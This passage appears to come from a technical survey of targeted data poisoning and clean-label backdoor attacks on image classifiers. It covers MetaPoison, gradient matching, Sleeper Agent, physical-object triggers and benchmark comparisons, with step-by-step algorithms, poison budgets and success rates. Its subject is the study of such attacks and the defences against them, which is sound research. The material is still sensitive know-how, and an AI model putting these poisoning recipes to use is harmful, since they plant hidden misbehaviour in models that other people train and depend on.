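The attacker then adjusts the pixels to lower the attacker's loss at θ₂, which requires differentiating through only two steps.

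Poisons made this way on a single surrogate were ineffective, because they fitted only that network at that stage of its training. Huang and colleagues therefore used 24 surrogates, which had trained for between 0 and 23 epochs (passes through the data), one for each number of epochs. Each update of the poisons lowered the attacker's loss averaged over all 24 models. Every surrogate then trained for another epoch on clean data, and any that reached the end of the range restarted from new random parameters. Without these restarts, the success rate in one test fell from 60% to 51%.

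After 60 updates, the poisons pushed a surrogate only slightly towards misclassifying the chosen input two steps later, not enough to cause the error. But a victim model trains for thousands of steps, so these small effects accumulate.

Against a fine-tuned CIFAR-10 network, MetaPoison reached a 100% success rate with about 25 poisons, or 0.05% of the training set. Shafahi and colleagues had reached about 60% with twice as many poisons and an overlay. Against networks trained from scratch, where feature collision never succeeded, MetaPoison succeeded between 40% and 90% of the time with 500 poisons, depending on the architecture and the classes. Those poisons made up 1% of the training set and 10% of one class. Pixel changes were limited to 8/255, plus a slight shift in colours. Huang and colleagues also plotted the poisons' features and found that they did not collide with those of the chosen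 input, so the poisons must work in some other way.

Poisons made on one architecture usually worked on others. With 0.5% of the training set poisoned, the attack also succeeded more than 15% of the time on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose users can't see its architecture or training procedure. An attacker can't be sure that a victim will collect every poison, but the attack can still work with only some of them. In one test, 500 poisons drawn at random from a set of 5,000 worked better than 500 that Huang and colleagues had optimised as a set.

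The disadvantage is the cost. Huang and colleagues needed about six GPU-hours to make 500 poisons for CIFAR-10. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, express the cost in epochs of ordinary training. Each of the 60 updates involves 24 models and three training steps per model, and they double the total to account for differentiating through the steps:

3 × 2 × 60 × 24 = 8,640

They add 253 epochs for preparing the surrogates, for a total of 8,893. (The numbers from 0 to 23 add up to 276, so the total should be 8,916.) Caching and parallel computing reduce the time, but Geiping and colleagues estimate that poisoning ImageNet this way would take over 500 GPU-days.

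### Imitating a mislabelled image

Geiping and colleagues avoid simulating training at all. They start from what an attacker without any constraints would do, which is to put the otter photograph into the training set with the label "Labrador". The victim would then lower the attacker's loss directly. All that the mislabelled photograph contributes to training is its gradient, so correctly labelled dogs that produce the same gradient would have the same effect. The attacker therefore wants

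∇L(c, t, θ) ≈ (1/P) · Σ ∇L(xᵢ + Δᵢ, t, θ)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. The label t is wrong for the otter on the left side and correct for the dogs on the right.

If this held for every θ the victim passes through, training on the poisons would amount to training on the mislabelled otter. But gradients change greatly in length during training, so no fixed set of pictures can match them throughout. Geiping and colleagues match only the direction. With a for the gradient on the left and p for the sum of the poisons' gradients, they minimise

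B(Δ) = 1 − (a · p) / (‖a‖·‖p‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Take a model with only two parameters. Suppose that the mislabelled otter's gradient is (3, 4) and that of an unaltered Labrador is (4, −3). Their inner product is 3·4 + 4·(−3) = 0, so the cosine is 0, and a small training step on the Labrador leaves the attacker's loss almost unchanged. The attacker now alters the Labrador until its gradient is (4, 3). The inner product becomes 24, and since both gradients have length 5, the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. A training step of size 0.1 moves the parameters by −0.1·(4, 3) = (−0.4, −0.3). To first order, this changes the attacker's loss by

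3·(−0.4) + 4·(−0.3) = −2.4

A step on the mislabelled otter would have changed it by −2.5, so the altered Labrador is nearly as effective. In practice, the victim averages the gradients of a batch. If the Labrador is one of 128 pictures, its effect shrinks to about −0.02 per step, and the other 127 may have the opposite effect.

Feature collision is a special case of gradient matching. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the inner product of two examples' gradients equals the inner product of their inputs to the layer times the inner product of the loss gradients at its output. *TraceGuard* (2026), a paper on filtering poisons out of multimodal data, builds on this factorisation. A dog that collides perfectly with the otter has the same features and carries the label t, so its gradient at the final layer is identical to that of the mislabelled otter. In earlier layers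 the two pictures still have different representations, so their gradients can differ too. This is another reason collisions mostly fail when every layer can change. The cosine objective, by contrast, covers the parameters of all the layers.

### The algorithm

The attacker needs a network trained on clean data, which can be a public one, and keeps its parameters fixed.

1. Compute the gradient a of the mislabelled chosen input.
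2. Pick P pictures from the target class and give each a random perturbation within the bound.
3. Randomly shift, crop and perhaps flip each poison, as the victim's data augmentation will.
4. Compute the poisons' combined gradient, the value of B, and the derivative of B with respect to every pixel.
5. Move each pixel by a small amount in the direction that lowers B, and clip the result to the bound.
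6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 250 rounds.
7. Start again from step 2 with the same pictures and new random perturbations, eight times in all, and keep the poisons with the lowest B.

In step 4 the attacker differentiates a gradient, because the pixels determine the poisons' gradient and that gradient determines B. This takes more computation than ordinary differentiation, but the attacker only needs to process the poisons and doesn't need to update the surrogate. The whole computation takes about as long as one epoch of training.

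Geiping and colleagues tested variations of the attack on ResNet-18, with 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and a bound of 16/255. The victim used data augmentation in every case.

| Version of the attack | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Full attack | 91% |
| No augmentation while making the poisons | 33% |
| 50 rounds instead of 250 | 40% |
| Matching the gradient's length as well as its direction | 61% |

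Augmenting the images while making the poisons matters because a perturbation that works only at one exact position fails once the victim shifts the picture. Poisons made without augmentation succeeded every time when the victim didn't augment the data either.

Restarts help because the search can get stuck at a poor solution, and the attacker can compare the results by B without training a victim. Using several surrogates makes the poisons less dependent on one set of parameters, but the attacker must first train all of them. Geiping and colleagues conclude that augmentation can replace an ensemble of eight models, which succeeded 79% of the time without augmentation. Their table lists this run as having no data augmentation by the victim, so the comparison may not be quite even. For ImageNet, they used only restarts and augmentation.

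### What the descent proposition proves

The surrogate's parameters stay fixed while the attacker makes the poisons, but the victim's parameters change at every step. Geiping and colleagues prove a condition under which the attacker's loss still falls. Let g be the gradient of the victim's full training loss at some step, g_adv the gradient of the attacker's loss, γ the angle between them and α the step size. They assume that:

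- the victim uses plain gradient descent;
- the attacker's loss has a lower limit;
- the gradient of the attacker's loss never changes by more than C times the distance the parameters move.

Then

new attacker's loss ≤ old attacker's loss − α·‖g_adv‖·‖g‖·cos γ + α²·C·‖g‖²

The second term on the right is the gain from alignment, and the third is the most that the curvature of the loss can take back. The attacker's loss therefore falls whenever

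α·C < cos γ · ‖g_adv‖/‖g‖

The ratio of lengths here follows the paper's proof, because the main text inverts it. In the two-parameter example, the right-hand side is 0.96 and α is 0.1, so the step is certain to help the attacker if C is below 9.6.

According to the second part of the proposition, if the cosine stays above a fixed positive number from a certain step onwards, g_adv shrinks towards zero and the victim ends up at a stationary point of the attacker's loss. This also requires that the steps don't shrink too quickly, a condition missing from the proposition.

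None of this guarantees a successful attack. The attacker's loss may still be high at a stationary point, and the model may still recognise the otter. More importantly, the attacker can't ensure that the cosine stays positive. The algorithm aligns the gradients at one set of parameters, but the victim's model passes through thousands of others during training. The algorithm also aligns only the poisons' gradient, whereas g includes the gradients of all the clean pictures. The proof doesn't cover momentum or random batches, which real victims use.

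Geiping and colleagues therefore measured the cosine while training two ResNet-18 networks, one on clean data and one on poisoned data. On clean data it started positive but turned negative, which means that ordinary training raises the attacker's loss. It stayed positive throughout training on the poisoned data. This supports the explanation, although the evidence comes from particular training runs.

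Jian and Yang later replaced the assumption of lasting alignment with a limit on how fast alignment can decay. Their attack on vision-language models suits this approach because the victim starts from public parameters. Let m₀ be the margin by which the initial model favours the correct answer over the attacker's. Let A₀ be the inner product, at the start, of the margin's gradient and the training gradient. After H steps of size α,

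margin ≤ m₀ − H·α·A₀ + (H·α²/2)·(a·(H − 1) + b)

Here a and b are constants that depend on how quickly the gradients can change. A negative margin means the model now favours the attacker's answer, averaged over the examples the attacker used. The gain grows in proportion to H, but the penalty grows roughly with H². With small steps, the bound can guarantee a negative margin only if A₀ exceeds about √(2·a·m₀). Clean examples also count towards A₀, so if 2% of the data is poisoned, the poisons must be very well aligned to make a difference.

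The same analysis suggests making more poisons than necessary and keeping the best aligned. This raised the success rate by about six or seven percentage points on each of three tasks, compared with choosing randomly among the finished poisons. Random perturbations of the same size had almost no effect. The bound covers only plain gradient descent, and its penalty suggests that long training from random parameters is a much harder case than a short round of fine-tuning.

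### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Geiping and colleagues tested the attack on ten random pairs of a chosen input and a target class. For each pair, they made one set of poisons and trained eight new victim models on CIFAR-10 with it. They counted an attack as successful only if the victim assigned the chosen input to the target class. With 500 poisons and a bound of 16/255, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on ResNet-18, compared with 43% for MetaPoison. Replacing only the objective with that of the original collision attack or Bullseye Polytope lowered the rate to 1% or 4%, respectively. On a shallower six-layer network with a looser bound of 32/255, those two objectives reached 53% and 79%, compared with 86% for gradient matching. Clean accuracy fell by about 0.1 percentage points. Gradient matching scores lower on a standard benchmark with a bound of 8/255.

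For ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues made the poisons using public pre-trained networks in under four GPU-hours. They then trained victim models from scratch on the poisoned data. With a perturbation bound of 8/255 and 0.05% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on ResNet-18. This was the first targeted poisoning attack to work on modern networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet. The success rate is a rough estimate because each of the ten cases was tested on only one victim model.

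The budgets are also larger than they look. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of similar size, so the budget in several of the experiments, 0.1% of the training set, is about as many pictures as one class contains, and 0.05% is about half a class. An attacker would have to supply or alter a large part of the Labrador pictures, which is much harder than adding a few hundred pictures to a collection of over a million.

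However, the attack could succeed without many of these poisons. When Geiping and colleagues removed a random half of the victim's ImageNet data, poisons included, all five attacks they tried succeeded. When they removed 70%, three of the five did.

The attack was weaker on Google's Cloud AutoML, even with a bound of 32/255 and 0.1% of ImageNet poisoned. Geiping and colleagues trained five models there on the same poisoned data. All five ranked the target class among their top five labels for the chosen otter image, but only one ranked it first.

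Attacking several chosen inputs at once is harder than attacking one, because a smaller share of the poisons matches each input's gradient. With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the success rate fell from 90% for one input to 65% for two and 36% for four. With 2,000 poisons and 16 inputs, it was 18%. The inputs were random pictures with little in common, unlike the triggered pictures to which Souri and colleagues later applied gradient matching.

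Gradient matching is still in use. *SAGE* uses it as one of three clean-label attacks to test a defence, and *Winter Soldier* (2025) adapts it to text. A newer alternative uses influence functions, which estimate how a small change to one training example would change the finished model, based on the shape of the loss around the final parameters and without retracing the training. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes Infusion, an attack by Rosser and colleagues that uses these estimates to choose and alter training examples. Infusion changed behaviour reliably only in vision models, and its effects in transformers and language models faded with longer training.

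### Why some inputs are easier to attack

Success rates vary widely between chosen inputs, which averages hide. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 airplanes, with each of the nine other classes as the target class in turn. Each of the 900 attacks poisoned 1% of the training set and was tested on eight trained victim models. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks succeeded on all eight victims, while 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

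One way to predict how vulnerable a picture is to the attack, without running it, is to train 100 models on clean data and record how often they classify the picture correctly, counting every epoch of every run. The attack succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 airplanes classified correctly most often, compared with 94% on the 50 classified correctly least often. The confidence of a finished model predicts success much less reliably. Finished models classified two groups of airplanes with over 99.8% confidence, but the attack succeeded 47% of the time on one group and 91% on the other, which had the slightly higher confidence.

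Some of the contrast between high and low scores is not due to poisoning. Clean models often get low-scoring pictures wrong, and the clean model already gave the attacker's label in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of picture and target class. Xu and colleagues excluded these from a later analysis but do not say that they did so here. In a random sample of 200 airplanes, the correlation between the score and the success rate of gradient matching was only −0.14. The score seems useful mainly for finding extreme cases, and it failed to predict success on Tiny-ImageNet.

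Another measure follows directly from the idea behind gradient matching. Starting from a clean model, Xu and colleagues take a single step along the gradient of the mislabelled chosen input and find the shortest step that changes the prediction:

δ = min{ η > 0 : f(c; θ − η·∇L(c, t, θ)) = t }

Perfectly aligned poisons would push the model in this direction, so δ measures how far they would have to push it. Unlike the score from clean training, δ also depends on the target class. For each of the ten true classes, Xu and colleagues compared the hardest and easiest target classes to reach. The average δ was larger for the hardest in eight of the ten. For ships, it was 0.119 for the hardest target class, where the attack succeeded 67% of the time, and 0.085 for the easiest, where it succeeded 93% of the time.

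Attack success varies more between inputs when there are fewer poisons. With 500 poisons, attacks on dogs succeeded 96% of the time for the pictures that clean models classified most reliably and 99% for those they classified least reliably. With 50 poisons, the rates were 26% and 66%.

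## Hidden triggers in models trained from scratch

Gradient matching makes a model misclassify one chosen picture, and it weakens quickly when the attacker targets several. A backdoor has to work on every source-class picture that carries the trigger, including pictures the attacker has never seen. Souri and colleagues adapted gradient matching to this task in Sleeper Agent, the first hidden-trigger attack that works on networks trained from scratch. Sleeper Agent attacks image classifiers and is unrelated to the later language-model study of the same name.

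### Matching the average of many triggered pictures

Suppose that the source class is "dog" and the target class is "cat". The attacker pastes the trigger on K pictures of dogs, labels them "cat" and computes the average gradient of the surrogate's loss:

a = (1/K) · Σ ∇L(T(xₖ), t, θ)

Here T(xₖ) is the k-th dog picture with the trigger added, and t is the label "cat". A dirty-label attacker would add these pictures to the training set with that label. Souri and colleagues leave them out and alter M correctly labelled cat pictures, within a perturbation bound, until the combined gradient of the cat pictures points in the same direction as a. They measure alignment with the same cosine as in targeted poisoning.

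Averaging the gradients favours parameter changes that help the attack on all the triggered dogs. Suppose a model has only two parameters, and two triggered dogs have the gradients (3, 4) and (3, −4). A poison with the first gradient has an inner product of 25 with that dog's gradient but 9 − 16 = −7 with the other's, so training on it makes the second dog harder to misclassify. A poison with the average gradient, (3, 0), has an inner product of 9 with both, so a small training step on it lowers the attacker's loss for each dog.

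The training set still contains thousands of clean dogs labeled "dog", and training on them discourages a solution that meets the attacker's goal by classifying every dog as a cat. The trigger distinguishes these dogs from the pictures the attacker wants misclassified. In the main experiment, accuracy on clean source-class pictures was 91.5% for the poisoned models and 92.4% for the unpoisoned ones.

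### Large gradients and a retrained surrogate

The cosine compares the directions of gradients and ignores their length, so a poison's gradient can be perfectly aligned and still be too short to have much effect. Pictures that the surrogate already classifies confidently have short gradients. Souri and colleagues therefore compute the gradient of every target-class picture on the clean surrogate and poison the M pictures with the longest gradients.

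These are mostly pictures that are hard for the model to classify, which also make the best poisons when the trigger is visible. Wu and colleagues list three measures of difficulty that attackers have used: gradient size, loss, and the number of times a model forgets the picture. According to *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023), an earlier comparison of the three in clean-label attacks found that selecting pictures by forgetting worked best. Souri and colleagues compared gradient size only with random selection, so another measure might have worked better.

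The other addition is retraining. Poisons made on a surrogate that has trained only on clean data can overfit to it and lose their alignment on the victim, which trains on the poisons. Sleeper Agent therefore updates the surrogate at intervals:

1. Train the surrogate on clean data.
2. Select the M target-class pictures with the longest gradients and give each a random perturbation within the bound.
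3. Adjust the perturbations for 50 steps to improve the alignment, applying random shifts and flips as the victim would.
4. Retrain the surrogate on the whole training set, with the current poisons in place.
5. Continue from step 3 with the new parameters, until the poisons have had 250 steps and the surrogate four rounds of retraining.

The table gives the success rate of each version on ResNet-18, with 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and a bound of 16/255.

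| Version of the attack | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Trigger always in the bottom-right corner | 19.25% |
| Trigger in random positions | 33.95% |
| Random positions and retraining | 59.42% |
| Random positions and selection by gradient size | 63.49% |
| Random positions, retraining and selection | 85.27% |

Retraining and selection each added between 25 and 30 points to the version with random positions. Together they added 51, nearly the sum of their separate gains, so they seem to fix different weaknesses. Two rounds of retraining gave 71% and eight gave 86%, hardly better than four. Souri and colleagues also found that the alignment was much higher throughout the victim's training with the full attack than without retraining and selection.

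### Results on CIFAR-10

In these experiments, the surrogate and the victim had the same architecture but different random starting parameters. The trigger was a colourful eight-by-eight-pixel patch covering 6% of the picture. With 500 poisons, the attack succeeded 85% of the time on ResNet-18, 75% on VGG11 and 73% on MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones. Overall clean accuracy fell by no more than 0.3 percentage points.

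Smaller budgets still had some effect on ResNet-18:

| Poisons | Share of the training set | Share of the target class | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.1% | 1% | 24.7% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 2% | 49.8% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 5% | 72.5% |
| 400 | 0.8% | 8% | 81.4% |
| 500 | 1% | 10% | 85.3% |

With 50 poisons, the models still classified 61% of the triggered pictures correctly and assigned 25% to the target class. They put the remaining 14% in other classes, perhaps because the patch hid part of the object.

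The attack works much better with a larger perturbation bound. With 500 poisons, the success rate was 37% at 8/255, 56% at 10/255, 63% at 12/255 and 78% at 14/255. Souri and colleagues ran these tests because an earlier study had found that people can detect poisoned images by inspection. A careful reviewer is most likely to notice the poisons with the largest perturbations, which were also the most effective.

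The design of the patch matters little. With a new random patch in every run, the average success rate was 82%. *Silent Killer* (2023) also optimises the trigger. It first finds a pattern that pushes a clean surrogate model's predictions for source-class images towards the target class, then makes the poisons by gradient alignment. Adding alignment worked much better than optimising the trigger alone. An optimised trigger still needs the usual test on an unpoisoned model, to check whether it works without the poisons.

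Sleeper Agent's poisons don't all have to come from the target class. When Souri and colleagues selected the images with the largest gradients from all ten classes, each with its correct label, the attack succeeded 42% of the time with 500 poisons and 67% with 1,500. A reviewer who suspects that one class is the target therefore can't assume that all the poisons are in it.

Earlier clean-label backdoors nearly always failed under the same conditions. Souri and colleagues ran three attacks on the same class pairs with 500 poisons and a bound of 16/255, training three architectures from scratch. Saha and colleagues' hidden-trigger attack succeeded 4.09% of the time on average, Turner and colleagues' attack 3.66%, and Sleeper Agent 80.47%. The comparison puts Turner and colleagues' attack at a disadvantage because it normally uses a plainly visible trigger, which Souri and colleagues had to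 make faint in the training images to stay within the bound. The failure of Saha and colleagues' attack is more informative, since it already had a bound of this kind and was designed for frozen features.

All these averages combine very different results for different class pairs. The runs with random patches had a standard error of 5.8 points over 24 trials, which implies a standard deviation of about 28 points. In the main setting, most trials had success rates above 95%, but a few did badly enough to lower the average to 85%. Souri and colleagues suggest that some classes contain objects so large that they dominate the picture even with a patch on it.

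*Checkerboard* later tested Sleeper Agent with a single source class on CIFAR-10. With 500 poisons at the published settings, the success rate was 61%, well within the variation in Souri and colleagues' own results. With 20 poisons and a bound of 10/255, it was 0.7%, which is unsurprising because the attack reaches only 25% with 50 poisons and a looser bound.

### Other architectures and ImageNet

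An attacker who uses a single surrogate does much worse without knowing the victim's architecture. Poisons made on ResNet-18 succeeded 29% of the time on MobileNetV2 and 32% on VGG11. Transfer between two architectures can also depend on which one is the surrogate, as poisons made on VGG11 succeeded 57% of the time on ResNet-18.

Using several surrogates recovers part of the loss. Souri and colleagues made poisons on two copies of MobileNetV2 and two of ResNet-34, and these succeeded 70% of the time on ResNet-18 and 46% on VGG11. The first figure overstates how well the attack transfers, because ResNet-34 is a deeper version of ResNet-18. When they attacked each of their three main architectures using surrogates of the other two, the success rates were 63% on ResNet-18, 55% on VGG11 and 42% on MobileNetV2. Six surrogates that included the victim's architecture gave an average of 73%. They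 did not retrain any of these surrogates, so the full method might transfer better, though it would take more computation. Against a ResNet-18 victim, four retrained copies of ResNet-18 reached 88%, only three points more than one copy.

On ImageNet, Souri and colleagues poisoned 0.05% of the training set (500 images by their count), with perturbations bounded at 16/255, and retrained the surrogate twice. The attack succeeded 44% of the time on ResNet-18 and 41% on MobileNetV2, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. The ResNet-18 rate fell to 22% without retraining, 27% with half as many poisons, and 28% with half the perturbation bound. Enlarging the patch from 30 by 30 pixels to 45 by 45 raised the rate from 44% to 51%.

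The poisoned ImageNet models were two to three percentage points less accurate than the clean ones. But the clean models appear to be public pre-trained networks with their own training procedure, so the poisons may not have caused the gap.

Sleeper Agent is also less reliable on large images than the reported 44% success rate suggests. *Checkerboard* ran it on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with 520 poisons and the same bound, and the success rate was zero, even though the poisons made up 0.4% of the training set, eight times the share in the original experiment. The test covered only one pair of classes, which may have been a hard one.

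### Real objects as triggers

Sleeper Agent still requires someone to paste a patch into the image at test time. For an attacker in front of a camera, a physical trigger such as a pair of sunglasses is easier to use. In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, Dao, Doan and Wong (2026) consider an employee who wears sunglasses to make a face-recognition system identify them as the chief executive. The training set contains slightly altered, correctly labelled photographs of the executive, but none of the employee in those sunglasses.

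In these attacks, the victim fine-tunes a pre-trained network instead of training one from scratch. In the harder version, the victim adjusts every layer, so the features can change during training, as they can when training from scratch. The attacker knows the architecture, can alter some of the target-class pictures, and has photographs of the source class with the trigger object.

A real object changes in size, position, angle and lighting between photographs, so a model that memorises one fixed pattern will often miss the object. Dao and colleagues borrow from dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a few examples that have the same effect on a model. They compress mislabelled source-class photographs containing the object into a few target-class pictures, and compare three ways of doing this.

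- **Parameter matching** trains a copy of the surrogate for several steps on the mislabelled photographs. The attacker then alters the poisons so that one training step on them ends near the same place. If θ₀ is the common starting point, θ* the end point of the copy and θ₁ the result of the step on the poisons, the attacker minimises ‖θ₁ − θ*‖² / ‖θ₀ − θ*‖². A value of 1 can mean that the step didn't move the model at all, and 0 means that it reached θ*.
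- **Gradient matching** uses the same cosine as Sleeper Agent but a different loss for the triggered photographs, max(F_s − F_t, −k), where F_s and F_t are the model's scores for the source and target classes. This keeps pushing until the target class leads by k.
- **Feature matching** minimises the distance between the average features of the poisons and those of the triggered photographs. The earlier hidden-trigger attack matched individual pairs of pictures.

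Dao and colleagues retrain the surrogate as Sleeper Agent does. They also save its parameters at many points during training and sample from these at random while making the poisons, so that the poisons suit more than one stage of training. Some of their experiments replace the hard perturbation bound with a penalty on large or abrupt changes, because clipping to the bound leaves visible noise on faces.

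### Faces and animals

For the face experiments, ten volunteers posed for 3,344 ordinary photographs and 9,790 with one of seven objects. Dao and colleagues added 90 people from a public collection, which brought the total to 12,675 ordinary photographs of 100 people. The animal set has 14,081 ordinary photographs of 46 species. The source class is "cat", and another 1,406 photographs show cats with a tennis ball, a phone or a book.

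The main tests used two objects from each set, with one random pair of classes per object. The attacker poisoned 10% of the target class (26 to 30 pictures) with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The table gives average success rates over three trials when the victim fine-tuned every layer. The dirty-label attack in the second column adds mislabeled real photographs of the source class with the object to the training set.

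| Object | Dirty-label attack | Gradient matching | Feature matching | Parameter matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunglasses | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.3% | 65.8% |
| Fake beard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Tennis ball | 73.0% | 75.3% | 59.2% | 26.9% |
| Phone | 56.4% | 61.5% | 32.2% | 2.2% |

Faces are the easier case because sunglasses always sit in the same place on a face, while a tennis ball can be anywhere near a cat. When the victim retrained only the last layer, all three methods succeeded at least 85% of the time with every object. Pasting a digital image of the object on mislabelled pictures worked much less well under full fine-tuning, succeeding 1% to 60% of the time. This supports the argument that a fixed pattern doesn't prepare a model for the real object. Adding correctly labelled target-class pictures that contained the object almost never worked.

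Dao and colleagues conclude that clean-label poisons can outperform mislabelled photographs. On the animals, gradient matching did so with both objects, but its lead with the tennis ball was smaller than the variation between trials. The clean-label attacks also used more photographs of the object, drawing on half of those available (for the animals, more than 200 per object on average), while the dirty-label attack used about 30. The success rates were calculated on all the photographs, including the half used to make the poisons, so they may overstate how well the clean-label attacks work on new ones.

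In a direct comparison under full fine-tuning, their gradient matching succeeded 74% of the time with the tennis ball and 66% with the phone, against 63% and 51% for Sleeper Agent. The perturbation bound mattered less than for networks trained from scratch. With 10% of the class poisoned, the tennis ball worked 55% of the time at 4/255 and 65% at 16/255. The number of poisons mattered more. At 16/255, the success rate was 17% with 2.5% of the class poisoned and 93% with 30% poisoned.

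The trigger is not completely hidden, either. Dao and colleagues found the shapes of sunglasses and beards in the altered portraits, and several tennis-ball features in a poisoned picture of a koala. The optimisation had added faint versions of these objects, although no training picture contains the real ones.

The attack fails most seriously when the attacker makes the poisons on a different architecture from the victim's. In a test with the tennis ball trigger and 20% of the target class poisoned, such poisons succeeded at most 2.4% of the time. Sleeper Agent still succeeded about 30% of the time in a comparable test with networks trained from scratch. Fine-tuning starts from fixed, pre-trained parameters, and the poisons may fit those too closely to work on any other network. Even with the right architecture, the attack succeeded only 22% of the time on a small vision transformer. Using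 all four architectures together as surrogates raised the success rate to 87–94% on the three convolutional networks and 37% on the transformer, but the surrogates then included each victim's architecture.

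## How the attacks compare under equal conditions

Success rates from the original papers are a poor basis for ranking the attacks, because the papers tested them under different conditions. Shafahi and colleagues succeeded in every trial with a single poison, but it only had to change the last layer of a known two-class network. Souri and colleagues needed 500 poisons to reach 85% success, yet their result is more impressive because they attacked ten-class networks trained from scratch.

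Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt four attacks in one framework to find out how much the experimental setup matters. Two were targeted attacks (feature collision and convex polytope) and two were backdoors (Turner and colleagues' hard-to-classify images and Saha and colleagues' hidden trigger). The original setups differed widely. On CIFAR-10, for example, the smallest perturbation bound was 8/255 for Turner and colleagues, 16/255 for Saha and colleagues and 25.5/255 for convex polytope, while feature collision only penalised large changes. Some of the rebuilt poisons were not clean-label in any useful sense, such as a picture of a cat that feature collision had made unrecognisable.

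### Changing one condition at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced a main experiment from each paper, then changed one part of the setup at a time. They ran 100 trials for most versions, so the standard error is at most about five percentage points. Each trial used randomly chosen classes and pictures and one of ten trained networks.

| Set-up | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Hard-to-classify images | Hidden trigger |
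| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close to the original | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Standard optimiser, normalised and augmented data | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 victim | 4% | no change | 80% | 18% |
| Bound of 8/255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Pre-training on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10 | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | no change | 2% |

"No change" means the original set-up already met the condition. The paper gives the hidden-trigger attack's original bound as 16/255 in one place and 8/255 in another, so the drop from 69% to 59% may only be variation between two runs.

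Each attack almost entirely failed under at least one change, but no single change did this to all of them. Some of the failures were predictable. In Turner and colleagues' own experiments, a patch in one corner had failed under random crops and flips until they used all four corners. Their attack was also never meant for fine-tuning, so the 2% in the CIFAR-100 row is little evidence of how well it works.

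The paper also concludes that networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual optimiser for image networks, are much harder to poison than those trained with Adam, a common alternative. Its figures support this only for the polytope attack, whose success rate on augmented data was 37% with Adam and 12% with SGD. Feature collision succeeded slightly more often with SGD (51%) than with Adam (42%).

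Details that are easy to overlook also had large effects. When Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced the patch in Turner and colleagues' attack with the coloured patch from the hidden-trigger attack, keeping the size the same, the success rate fell from 86% to 2%. Flipping the chosen picture left to right at test time cut the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 7% and that of the polytope attack from 88% to 40%. This is a problem for an attacker who wants to hide a physical object, since a camera will never take exactly the planned picture. The choice of classes mattered less than the paper suggests. On the pairs of classes used in the original work, the two targeted attacks succeeded 80% and 83% of the time, slightly less than on random pairs.

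Dataset size affected two of the attacks in opposite ways. Schwarzschild and colleagues always poisoned 1% of the data but increased the training set from 500 pictures to 50,000. The polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while that of Turner and colleagues' attack rose from 6% to 92%. Turner and colleagues' attack succeeded only 4% of the time with 200 poisons among 20,000 pictures, then 30% with 300 poisons and 68% with 400, which suggests that it depends more on the number of poisons than on their share of the data. A 1% budget therefore favours the polytope attack on a small dataset and Turner and colleagues' attack on a large one.

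### The benchmark

To compare the attacks fairly, Schwarzschild and colleagues used the same list of images to attack, a perturbation bound of 8/255 and a trigger of five by five pixels throughout. They trained the victim models using SGD, with normalisation and random crops and flips.

The CIFAR-10 benchmark has two parts. In transfer learning, the victim takes a frozen network pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and trains a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures, 25 of them poisoned. The attacker has a ResNet-18, and the victim uses either that network or one of two that the attacker has never seen. In training from scratch, the victim trains on all 50,000 pictures, 500 of them poisoned, and the score is the average over three architectures. In both parts, the poisons are 1% of the training set and 10% of one class. A similar test on Tiny-ImageNet allows 250 poisons, half of one class.

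| Attack | CIFAR-10, last layer, known network | CIFAR-10, last layer, unknown network | CIFAR-10, from scratch | Tiny-ImageNet, from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% | 32% |
| Hard-to-classify images | 5% | 6.5% | 1% | 0% |
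| Hidden trigger | 10% | 9.5% | 1.7% | 0% |

(The paper prints 2.67% for the hidden trigger from scratch, but its scores on the three architectures were 0%, 4% and 1%, which average 1.67%.)

The lowest scores are hard to distinguish from ordinary mistakes. An unpoisoned ResNet-18 in the transfer test misclassifies about 20% of images. If it spread those errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would give the attacker's answer about 2% of the time without any attack.

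The benchmark's bound also applies to the trigger, which puts Turner and colleagues' attack at the same disadvantage as in Souri and colleagues' comparison. The attack's 1% score therefore applies only to a faint version of the patch.

Bullseye Polytope's 44% success rate on Tiny-ImageNet is surprising because feature-collision attacks usually fail when the victim trains every layer. The rate is too high to be chance, but with only 25 trials and a standard error of about ten points, it is too imprecise to determine whether the attack is better than gradient matching there.

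Even under this protocol, the ranking depends on the number of poisons. With 25 poisons, the polytope attack beat feature collision, as Zhu and colleagues had reported. Feature collision led by 59% to 38% with 100 poisons, and by 93% to 49% with 250 (every picture of one class). Extra poisons did not improve the two backdoor attacks.

### Later attacks and newer comparisons

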